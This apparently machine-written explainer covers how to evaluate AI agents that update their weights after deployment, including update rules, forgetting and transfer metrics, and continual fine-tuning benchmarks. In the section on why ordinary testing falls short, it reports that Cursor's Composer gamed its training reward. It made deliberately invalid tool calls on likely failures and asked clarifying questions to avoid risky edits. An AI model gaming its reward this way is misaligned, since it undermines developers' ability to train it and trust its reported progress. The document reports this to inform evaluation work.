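# Evaluating AI agents that update their weights during deployment

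## How an agent's weights change after it is deployed

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps, for example by calling tools or running code. Developers normally train and test the model, release it, and keep its weights fixed until the next release, so a score from before the release still describes the model people use. Some agents keep training after release, whether on the current task, a stream of tasks from one customer, or logs of the previous week's use. A score then describes the agent as it was when tested, and two copies that have worked for different users are no longer the same model. How to evaluate such an agent depends on what changes inside it.

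### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The weights determine how the model responds to a given input. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment.

Training moves the weights in small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad by some standard. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves each weight a little the other way:

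$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so many systems train an adapter instead. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W of the original model. The model computes with W + BA, and training changes only A and B. If W is square with 4,000 rows, it holds 16 million numbers, while A and B at rank 32 hold 256,000 in total, or 1.6% as many. A company can save, swap or delete an adapter separately from the base model, so one base model can serve many customers with different learned changes for each. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from a news site on AI, compares adapters to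 sticky notes in a cookbook and says they work poorly for large changes of skill.

### Experience in weights and experience in context

An agent can also improve without changing its weights. The system puts a record of past attempts in the context, the text the model reads before it responds, and the model uses that record. This is in-context learning, and something close to it is standard today. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes how a conventional model receives facts and corrections through its prompt, rereads them on every request and loses them when the request ends. A database of notes can supply them again for later requests, but the model still has to reread them.

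An agent can add to its context quickly, so an attempt that ended a minute ago can inform the next one, and anyone can read the context and delete a bad line. But context is finite, and every token in it requires computation on every call. Information stored in weights takes up no room in the prompt, but updating weights takes more time and computation, and nobody can remove a single lesson by hand. An update that helps with one task can also damage performance on another, which in severe cases is called catastrophic forgetting.

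Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct comparison of updating weights and keeping past attempts in context, in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments, including one code repository and one database. Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. The better of two weight-update methods raised that to 37.0%, the best way of keeping past attempts in context to 49.4%, and the two together to 51.6%, so most of the combined gain came from context. But agents with old attempts in context often skipped checks that the current task needed, and adding the weight update restored many of those checks. On the database tasks, which formed the longest stream at 44 tasks, weight updates and context performed about equally well.

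Streams of 21 to 44 tasks are too short to show what happens over months. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that context must reach a limit, because windows stay bounded and models attend unevenly to long inputs. Others expect windows to grow until one can hold half a year on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this view, without quite adopting it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. In evaluations of weight updates, a frozen agent with good notes is therefore a serious competitor.

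### How a system computes the update

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good output by raising the probability of each token in them. After deployment, these examples might be users' corrections or the agent's own successes.

Reinforcement learning lets the agent make its own attempts, scores each with a reward, and makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does this by comparing several attempts at one task. In the version that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, the agent makes 16 attempts, and each counts in the weight update by its reward minus the group's mean reward. If four succeed with reward 1 and twelve fail with reward 0, the mean is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

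Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's input includes extra information that the student's lacks, such as a successful attempt or an error message. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives a signal at every token, whereas a reward gives one number per attempt.

### Three regimes of updating

Deployed systems apply these methods on very different schedules. At one extreme, in test-time training with resets, the system updates its weights before answering each input and then restores the original weights. It may train on the worked examples that come with a puzzle, on similar examples from a store, on synthetic variants, or on the input with the model's own majority answer as a makeshift label. Every user therefore starts with the same model, and an evaluator can treat the agent almost as a frozen one that uses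 more computation per question.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines test-time training as a weight update during deployment that is conditioned on the current query or session. This definition does not specify how long the change lasts. Hou and colleagues use the term "continual learning at inference time" only when what the system writes back can influence later behaviour. Their distinction is more useful for evaluation because it separates agents whose starting point changes from those whose starting point stays fixed.

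In online updating over a stream of tasks, the system updates the weights from the agent's attempts at each task and their outcomes. The next task starts from the updated weights, so the order of the tasks affects the outcome. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, an update followed every round of 16 attempts, and the adapter carried over from task to task along with the optimizer's internal state (the running averages that shape each training step). The changes apply only to that deployment, and the base model stays the same for everyone else.

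In periodic retraining on logged use, the developer collects interactions from many users of a product, turns them into training data or rewards, trains a new checkpoint and ships it. What the model learns from one user's session then reaches all of them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent Composer as often as every five hours.

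### Online Experiential Learning

Retraining on logged use runs into two obstacles. The developer usually has no access to the environment where the agent worked, such as a client's internal systems, and that environment rarely hands out numerical rewards. A Microsoft team, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, designed a loop that needs neither:

1. On the user's side, the deployed model works through tasks, and the system records each trajectory, the alternating sequence of messages from the environment and actions by the model. It collects two sets.
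2. On the server, the same model reads the first set one trajectory at a time, together with the lessons it has already written, and appends new ones: a guess at a rule, say, or a strategy. Ten passes with different random seeds give ten lists of lessons.
3. The server cuts each trajectory in the second set just before every response by the model. Each cut leaves a prefix, a recorded situation in which the model has to act.
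4. A frozen copy of the model becomes the teacher. The student writes a response from the prefix alone. The teacher has one of the ten lists in front of the same prefix, and training pulls the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The updated model goes back to the user's side and the loop starts again.

The loss in step 4 is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}\right], \qquad d_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S_t \,\|\, T_t)$$

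where n is the number of tokens in the student's response and E the average over prefixes, lists of lessons and responses. S<sub>t</sub> holds the student's probabilities for token t, given the prefix and the response so far, and T<sub>t</sub> holds the teacher's, given the same text plus the lessons. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they agree. The lessons appear only on the teacher's side. To bring the loss down, the student has to behave as if it had read them, and so they end up in its weights. The technique comes from an earlier paper in the same series, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). Because the student only ever writes one response from a recorded situation, and nothing has to execute that response, the server never needs the user's environment.

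The team tested the loop on text versions of Frozen Lake (a 3×3 grid with two holes) and Sokoban (a 6×6 grid with one box to push), with the rules removed from the prompt. In Sokoban, a four-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of held-out maps at the start, 18.2% with the lessons in its context, and 21.4% after one round of consolidation, without the lessons in context. When raw trajectories replaced the lessons, the model solved 10.9% with them in context and only 7.8% after consolidation. Mirtaheri and colleagues, by contrast, got large gains from replaying raw attempts, probably because they kept successes, or at least the best of 16 tries, whereas a model that solves 7.5% of maps mostly records its own failures.

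These experiments show that the loop runs and can help. But the "users" were all copies of one game, so the experiments don't test how the loop handles real users, who want different things and sometimes contradict each other.

### How common such agents are

Most deployed models still do not update their weights. Transformer reports that developers freeze a frontier model's weights at deployment. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, finds that agents trained with reinforcement learning also typically stop learning once they are deployed.

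The exceptions are specialised products, and there are more of them than a year ago. Besides Cursor, they include Trajectory, a start-up whose platform retrains open-weight models on a client's own usage data. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory has 18 employees and a valuation of $300 million, has opened its platform to the public, and counts Nvidia and the legal-AI company Harvey among its clients. According to the trade publication MediaPost, the retraining is weekly, and the goal is to update hourly or at every interaction. Data companies have also begun to sell the tools. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a public preview of a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, with agent logs as one source of data. A proper count would be hard to make because, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders see only what the frontier laboratories publish about their practice.

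### Checkpoint or update rule

"How good is this agent?" becomes an ambiguous question once the agent learns. It may ask about a checkpoint: how well does the model with these weights do now? Or it may ask about the update rule, the procedure that turns a checkpoint and new experience into the next checkpoint: how well does it learn? *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a notation that keeps the two apart:

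$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

At stage n, an agent has weights θₙ, state sₙ stored outside the weights (such as notes), and new experience eₙ. Testing a checkpoint means scoring the agent with θₙ fixed, while testing the update rule U requires running U and examining the result. The same notation also describes an agent with frozen weights and a memory, where only s changes.

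Agents that start from the same checkpoint can perform very differently after updating their weights under different rules. Mirtaheri and colleagues started every run from the same checkpoint and gave each rule the same tasks in the same order. GRPO raised mean success from 28.8% to 37.0%, while a self-distillation rule called SDPO lowered it to 27.1%. On tasks in a suite of everyday apps, SDPO lowered success from 57.7% to 44.8%. Testing the starting checkpoint could not have distinguished these outcomes. A rule's effect also depends on the starting checkpoint and the tasks. Adding SDPO to in-context learning helped under two ways of choosing what to keep and hurt under two others.

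A checkpoint's score helps someone decide whether to use today's version of an agent, but a customer who signs a year's contract for an agent that will retrain every week depends mostly on the rule that updates its weights.

### Why ordinary testing falls short

If the evaluator stops the agent from learning during a test, the result covers only one checkpoint and provides no information about the rule that updates the agent's weights. If the evaluator lets it learn, the test items become training data and the agent changes during the test. Frequent releases make this worse, since an evaluation that takes a day outlasts four versions of a product that is updated every five hours. If each customer has a separate adapter, there is no single product to test. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart of IBM describes this as a problem for trust because a continuously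 learning model could behave differently for different users.

The agent's own behaviour also selects its training data. According to Jackson and colleagues, the pipeline for Cursor's Composer at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. In another case, the reward depended partly on Composer's edits, so it could safely avoid a risky edit by asking a clarifying question. The share of responses with edits fell until the team changed the reward. The average reward curve would have looked normal in both cases. Even without such exploits, two agents with the same update rule and the same users will act differently, see different consequences and train on different data. Training one agent on the other's data does not make them equal, either. Dong and colleagues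 found that a small model reached 31.1% on Frozen Lake after consolidating lessons from its own play, and 22.7% with lessons from a larger model.

A deployment also happens only once. Dwarkesh points out that training on code works so well partly because a thousand agents can try the same problem at once, each in an identical copy of the environment, while nobody can send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon. Evaluators face the same limit. Mirtaheri and colleagues could test each method on five orderings of the tasks because benchmark tasks restart from a clean state. A company that retrained its agent on March's users cannot rerun that month with a different update rule, or with a copy that did not learn.

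## Measuring gain, forgetting and transfer across checkpoints

An agent that keeps training can get better at new tasks while getting worse at old ones. To measure both changes, an evaluator scores several checkpoints on the same tasks and records the results in a table with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each task. The entry R(i,j) is the score on task j of the checkpoint saved after training on task i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) designed this table in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* for small image classifiers that learn one task after another. A language model also needs a row 0 for the base model before any of this training, because a pretrained model can already do part of most tasks.

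Each column needs a probe set, which is a set of test items that stays the same from row to row and that no checkpoint may train on. If the items changed between rows, a change in score could come from the items rather than the weights.

Suppose an agent trains on task A, then on B, then on C, with these (invented) scores in percent:

| Checkpoint | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0: base | 30 | 20 | 40 |
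| Row 1: after A | 70 | 25 | 40 |
| Row 2: after B | 75 | 65 | 45 |
| Row 3: after C | 50 | 60 | 75 |

### Final average, backward transfer and forgetting

The final average is the mean of the last row. With T tasks,

$$\text{final average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R(T,j) = \frac{50+60+75}{3} = 61.7$$

The base model averages 30 on the same tasks, so training has added 31.7 points. This difference is the agent's gain, which is its score minus the score of its frozen twin, a copy that gets the same tasks but does not learn from them. Here the frozen twin is the base model, whose scores are in row 0.

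Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. It compares each task's final score with the score just after the model trained on that task, which lies on the diagonal of the table:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left[R(T,j)-R(j,j)\right] = \frac{(50-70)+(60-65)}{2} = -12.5$$

The last task is excluded because no training follows it. A positive result means later training improved performance on earlier tasks, and a strongly negative result indicates catastrophic forgetting.

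Many evaluations measure forgetting from each task's best score instead. The survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Static Models*, gives the usual formula:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left[\max_{j \le k \le T-1} R(k,j) - R(T,j)\right] = \frac{(75-50)+(65-60)}{2} = 15$$

The 2.5-point difference between the two results comes entirely from task A. Training on B raised A from 70 to 75, and training on C brought it down to 50. Backward transfer starts from 70 and counts a loss of 20, while the peak-based formula starts from 75 and counts 25. Task B never rose above its diagonal score, so both formulas give it a loss of 5. Backward transfer is the better choice for measuring the net effect of everything after the training on A. Deciding whether to go back to an older checkpoint requires the peak, because the checkpoint after training on B scored 75 on task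 A.

Peak scores are biased too, though, and tend to be too high. Models sample their answers at random, so scores vary from run to run, and the best of many scores is partly luck. If this variation has a standard deviation of 2 points and the model never changes, the best of ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 5. At its fastest release pace, Cursor's Composer would reach a hundred checkpoints in three weeks. An evaluator with that many checkpoints should retest the one with the highest score before measuring any loss from it.

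A model can also score well on both formulas by learning little. An agent that learns nothing has nothing to forget, so it gets a perfect score of zero. In one experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, an ordinary network learned to recognise handwritten digits over 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, its final average was 53% and its backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, its final average was 43% and its backward transfer was −40 points. These figures imply that the average on the diagonal was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. With five passes, the network learned the tasks much better on average but then forgot much more. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore use transfer to choose between models with similar final averages.

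### Two forward figures

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a task the model has not trained on yet. Relative to the base, it is

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left[R(j-1,j)-R(0,j)\right] = \frac{(25-20)+(45-40)}{2} = +5$$

The result depends only on the last checkpoint before each task, so it does not reflect that training on A left C unchanged at 40.

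Some evaluations report a raw average on future tasks instead, which is the mean of all scores on tasks that the model has yet to train on:

$$\text{raw future average} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}R(i,j) = \frac{25+40+45}{3} = 36.7$$

The base model accounts for most of that 36.7, since it averages 33.3 when scored on B once and on C twice to match. A strong base model with an update rule that produces no transfer would have a high raw average and a forward transfer of zero. The raw average is more useful to a customer choosing between two agents for unfamiliar work, because it measures the performance they would get. A developer comparing update rules needs forward transfer, which subtracts the base model's average.

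The name "forward transfer" is also used for other comparisons. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the score of a network with random weights, which suits classifiers trained from scratch. A language model with random weights would score about zero on most agent tasks, so forward transfer in the example would be +35, nearly all of it due to pretraining. Chen, Sun and colleagues subtract the score of a model trained only on the task in question. If such models scored 68 on B and 85 on C, forward transfer would be −41.5, because the formula compares a model that has not trained on the task with one that has. The same table can give +5, +35 or −41.5 depending on the baseline, so a published figure is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated.

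### Items lost and items gained

All these formulas start from a task's average score, and two checkpoints with equal averages can get different questions right. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an update, it may have kept all 70, or it may have lost 30 and gained 30 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that the difference matters for knowledge, since remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the checkpoints question by question and count the changes:

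$$F = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{N}, \qquad G = \frac{\text{wrong before, right after}}{N}$$

N is the number of questions, and accuracy changes by exactly G − F. The paper's name for G is "backward transfer", but G can never be negative, so "items gained" is clearer.

Multiple-choice tests complicate the count because a lucky guess before the update can become an unlucky one after it. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Guesses then produce k − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so a model with accuracy a has a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of lucky answers. The expected share of losses due to luck is that share before the update times the error rate after it:

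$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% with no items gained, raw forgetting is 10%. Lucky answers before the update make up 20/3, or 6.7%, of the test. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after the update gives a correction of 2%, which leaves 8% forgetting. (The paper gives "about 6%" for the same fall, which does not follow from its formula.) The correction for gains is the same size, so the net change stays the same unless one of the corrected values would be negative and is set to zero.

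This correction removes too little, even on its own assumptions. A model that knows 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses afresh at the other 40 on every run scores 70 on average, with 10 correct guesses. On a second run with no training in between, 7.5 of those 10 should turn wrong, because a guess fails three times in four. The formula subtracts only 3, because it applies the 30% error rate for the whole test to questions with a 75% error rate, so the other 4.5 points would look like forgetting.

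Real models seem to repeat many of their guesses, which makes the problem smaller in practice. Reinforcement learning apparently changed one model in the study, INTELLECT-2, very little, and after correction it shows 1.3% of items lost and 1.4% gained. These figures give a rough noise level for the other results. Running the old checkpoint twice and counting the changes would check this directly.

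### What post-training does to knowledge

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each a checkpoint before and after some stage of post-training (the training that follows a model's first long pass over general text). They used 12 public benchmarks. A selection of the corrected totals, as shares of all questions:

| Training | Model | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|---|
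| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Reasoning training, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning training, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
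| Reasoning training, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

For Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, about one question in seven switched between correct and incorrect, but the changes mostly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of 1.4 points. Comparing only the averages would miss most of the change.

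In the conference version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) define "moderate" forgetting as 15%, give or take 5, so most of these totals are low. In much of the earlier literature, sequential fine-tuning often does more damage. The models that forget most tend to have narrow training data, so an agent that retrains on one customer's work may also forget more. But the study compares finished public models that differ in many ways at once, and for reasoning training on large datasets it finds no single factor that explains the results. Averaging the old and new weights, a popular remedy, did not reliably help.

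Totals also hide differences between subjects. In instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the questions in the "culture" category and gained 3.9%, while in mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. The culture category has only two small tests, on sports and film recommendations, so its large losses are weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Larger models mostly forgot less. After instruction tuning, the general Qwen2.5 models lost 8.5% of items at 3 billion parameters and 6.7% at 32 billion. Before tuning, the smaller model answered 50.2% of items correctly and the larger one 72.3%, after correcting for guessing. As a share of those correct answers, forgetting fell from 17% to 9%. With the small s1.1 dataset, losses fell from 7.7% of items at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. With further pretraining on code, losses showed no steady trend with size (6.8%, 7.6%,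 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest). Gains from instruction tuning mostly shrank with size, probably because larger models had less room to improve.

However, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting in seven models of up to 80 billion parameters fine-tuned on legal and medical data.

### Lost knowledge and lost behaviour

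A wrong answer after an update does not prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs and found that some coding models put the answer to a general question inside a block of code, while other models gave a number when the test required a letter. The coding models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a plain chat prompt, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format.

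An evaluator can run each probe item twice, once with the prompt that users would send and once with worked examples. If an item fails only with the ordinary prompt, the model can still produce the answer but no longer does by default. This is still a loss for an agent, because a tool call in the wrong format fails regardless of what the model has learned. However, it is probably easier to repair than missing knowledge.

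Thede and colleagues build their test suite around this distinction. It covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default (how readily it answers, and at what length), and how reliably it carries out instructions, including tool calls and commitments from earlier turns. None of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting they compared had tested tool use or commitments across turns, and agents depend on both. The suite has about 14,500 test samples from 30 benchmarks and scores each model relative to its starting checkpoint.

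One of the study's models, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 trained on legal data, gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. An evaluator who ran only the first two tests would have passed the update. Across the study, fine-tuning on example answers did the most damage. Training on preferences between pairs of answers did less, and could partly reverse the damage from fine-tuning. Some of the drift may be harmless. For example, the legal model's answers also became 4.3% less verbose, which some users would welcome.

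None of the sequence formulas above would measure such losses. Backward transfer and peak-based forgetting cover only tasks the model has trained on, and a deployed agent's training stream leaves out most of what its users may ask for. The table therefore needs extra columns for skills outside the stream, and the evaluator compares later scores in those columns with row 0.

### Loss of plasticity

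Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new things, and training can reduce it. An agent may keep every old skill and still learn less from each new task than it would have a year earlier. Forgetting scores do not measure this loss, and a falling diagonal is not enough to establish it, because later tasks may be harder.

Evaluators can separate the two by training a fresh copy of the base on the new task alone, with the same data and number of steps, and comparing its score with the diagonal. In the example, fresh copies scored 68 on B and 85 on C. The agent scored 65 and 75 just after training on those tasks, so it fell short by 3 and 10 points. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, but a shortfall that keeps growing over a long stream would be good evidence of lost plasticity. Learning speed is also worth measuring, since an agent may need twice the data to reach the same score as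 the fresh copy.

Reinforcement learning is one plausible cause of such a decline. If earlier updates have made the agent's attempts at a task nearly identical, those attempts will often earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

Protection against forgetting can also reduce plasticity directly. Thede and colleagues tried regularisation, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and found that it reduced forgetting only when it also reduced what the model gained from training. A developer who tunes an update rule only to reduce forgetting may therefore get an agent that hardly learns.

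### Drops between evaluation points

The table has one row per completed task, so it omits the thousands of intermediate states the model goes through between rows. In the example, the score on task A is 70 before training on B and 75 after. It could have fallen to 40 in the first few steps and then recovered, and every formula in this section would give the same result. De Lange and colleagues called such temporary drops the stability gap.

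How much a drop in the score on old tasks matters depends on when the agent updates. If a company retrains the agent on a server and ships only the finished checkpoint, users never encounter the intermediate states. But an agent that updates during use handles users' tasks in each intermediate state, so its lowest score on old tasks during an update is as important as its final score.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allowed for a table with more rows than tasks, up to one row per training example, so that each column becomes a learning curve. Running a suite of 14,500 samples at every step would take far too much compute, so a practical compromise is to run a few hundred probe items at short intervals and the full suite before each release. The extra rows should be closest together just after the agent switches to a new kind of work, when the updates are most likely to disturb old skills.

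Testing an agent at frequent checkpoints also shows which problems it solved and later failed. Harmon and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on "temporal forgetting", in which models under training solve a problem at one checkpoint and fail it at a later one. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show no change on a problem that the model fails at the start, solves halfway through and fails again at the end.

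## How benchmarks for continual fine-tuning are built and what they have found

Continual fine-tuning trains one model on a sequence of datasets or tasks, starting each stage from the previous checkpoint. A benchmark for it fixes the tasks, their order and the amount of training, and scores every checkpoint on every task. These choices affect how much forgetting the benchmark measures, sometimes as much as the training method does.

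### Tasks and their order

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines eight datasets that researchers still use. The tasks include judging the stance of Chinese texts, completing Python code, answering science questions and simplifying German news. Each task has 5,000 training samples and 500 test samples, according to *SAE-FD* (2026), which tests its own method on TRACE. Wang and colleagues considered earlier benchmarks too simple for chat models, which might also have seen the material during instruction tuning.

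Task order matters because earlier tasks are followed by more training stages in which the model can forget them. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses TRACE in two orders. Chinese stance detection comes first in one, with seven stages after it, and fifth in the other, with three after it. Average forgetting can therefore differ between the two orders even if the method protects old skills equally well in both.

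In one experiment with agents, the amount of forgetting depended heavily on the order of the tasks. In *TSRL*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on either ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, or WebShop, a simulated online shop, and then fine-tuned it on example solutions for the other. Success on ALFWorld fell by about 5 points (from 74.4% to 69.3%) after fine-tuning on WebShop, while success on WebShop fell by about 35 points (from 64.3% to 29.4%) after fine-tuning on ALFWorld.

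The similarity of the tasks also matters. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of ten algorithmic puzzles to see whether a training step on one would help or harm another. In 82% of pairs, the gradients pointed in broadly the same direction. The average similarity between the puzzles' gradients and those of a set of algebra tasks was almost exactly zero. A sequence from one family of tasks will therefore probably show less forgetting than one that switches between fields.

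### Boundaries, budgets and the checkpoint carried forward

Most benchmarks signal to the learner when one task ends and the next begins, and many methods for preventing forgetting depend on that signal. Among the methods Luo and colleagues compared, FIRE resets some of the weights at every switch, OSFT recalculates which directions of weight change to avoid, and a third saves a copy of the model and penalises later drift from it. A deployed agent gets no such signal when its users' work changes, so these benchmarks may overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

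The training budget limits how much a model can learn at each stage, and so how much it can later forget. Luo and colleagues divide 500 training steps evenly among the tasks in each sequence, so each task gets 50 steps in a ten-task sequence and 125 in a four-task sequence.

Comparing different kinds of method on an equal budget is harder, because methods that take the same number of training steps can still differ in how much computation they use and how much they change the weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, 2026), most of the weight-update methods received 500 examples and about 16 training steps per stage. But three of these methods also generated eight responses to each example, or 4,000 per stage, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning generated none. Supervised fine-tuning also collapsed at the learning rate used for the others, so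 in one test it ran at a tenth of that rate.

A benchmark must also specify which checkpoint starts the next stage. In their test on new domains, Harrington and colleagues use the one with the best score on the current task. This rule ignores older tasks, so it would choose a checkpoint that scores one point higher on biology even if it scores ten points lower on tool use. Like peak-based forgetting, it also favours lucky scores if the same small test set is used both to select the checkpoint and to grade it. A developer who cares about old skills could instead choose the checkpoint with the best average over old and new tasks.

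### Probe sets for general ability

TRACE also tests skills outside the training sequence, separately measuring how general ability, instruction following and safety change relative to the model before training. Wang and colleagues found that general ability and instruction following declined significantly. To counter this, they proposed adding written-out reasoning to the training answers.

The scoring rules also affect these results. On four of the eight TRACE tasks, the model's output must match the reference answer exactly, so a correct answer with an extra word scores zero. The code task gives partial credit for similar text. A drop on the strict tasks may reflect a change in format that would lower the score on the code task only slightly.

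TRACE consists of separate prompts and reference answers, with no tools or environment, so it lacks the agent-specific probes in the suite by Thede and colleagues.

### When an old answer should change

Losing an old answer is sometimes right, because facts change. Suppose a probe set contains 100 questions about companies, and ten of the answers change in January. An agent that learns all ten new answers and keeps the other 90 will score 90 against the old answer key, which looks like ten points of forgetting, while an agent that learns nothing will score 100. With an updated key, the scores reverse. A benchmark therefore needs separate sets of changed and stable facts, since low forgetting is only good on the stable ones. Harrington and colleagues call the failure to replace outdated facts "catastrophic memorizing".

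Dated text makes such tests possible. *TiC-LM* (2025) trains a model on 114 successive snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, one at a time. The snapshots contain 2.9 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as earlier benchmarks of this kind. The benchmark also includes dated tests from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and software documentation.

In TiC-LM, models trained only on new snapshots became significantly worse on old ones. Replay, which mixes old data back into the training, was essential to prevent this. However, a model that predicts old web pages less well may have lost useful knowledge, or its predictions may only have shifted toward newer facts. The tests on dated questions help distinguish these possibilities. TiC-LM continues pretraining on far more data than one customer's agent would produce, so its results may not apply to small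 updates.

Harrington and colleagues built a smaller test from four snapshots of Wikipedia taken between November 2025 and February 2026. They compared each snapshot with the next and extracted facts whose values had changed. For each of the three intervals, they used 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. Another 50 facts stayed the same throughout and were never used for training. For example, São Paulo's listed twinned administrative body changed to Buenos Aires, while the writer Jibra'il Dallal's place of death remained Aleppo.

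### Eight methods under four kinds of change

Harrington and colleagues used these facts in a wider comparison of eight methods, all on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off.

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | Edits a playbook of notes in the prompt |
| SFT | Trains all weights on correct answers |
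| SDFT | Trains all weights by self-distillation, with the previous stage's model as teacher |
| GRPO | Trains all weights by reinforcement learning on groups of eight attempts |
| SDPO | Trains all weights to prefer the model's better-scoring responses to its worse ones |
| Cartridges | Compresses text into a small trained component and leaves the model's weights fixed |
| In-place TTT | Updates some weights while reading an input, then resets them |

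SDPO here learns from pairs of responses, so its results provide little evidence about the self-distillation rule of the same name that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested. Cartridges and In-place TTT receive the material from all stages so far, which makes it easier for them to avoid forgetting. The other six receive only the current stage's material.

In the first test, the model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA raised finance accuracy by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. GEPA rewrites the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the loss came entirely from the rewriting. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above its starting score on all three tasks. SDPO also ended above its starting score on finance and biology. Both methods kept tool use near 55–60%. Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed mostly flat or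 declined.

The methods ranked differently on changed facts. GEPA scored highest, with 0.18 in the first interval and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which had done best on new domains, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on stable facts. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points over the untrained model on changed facts, and at most 6.2, without showing the same trade-off. Each test set has only 50 questions, so GEPA's loss on stable facts amounts to three questions and SDFT's to seven or eight.

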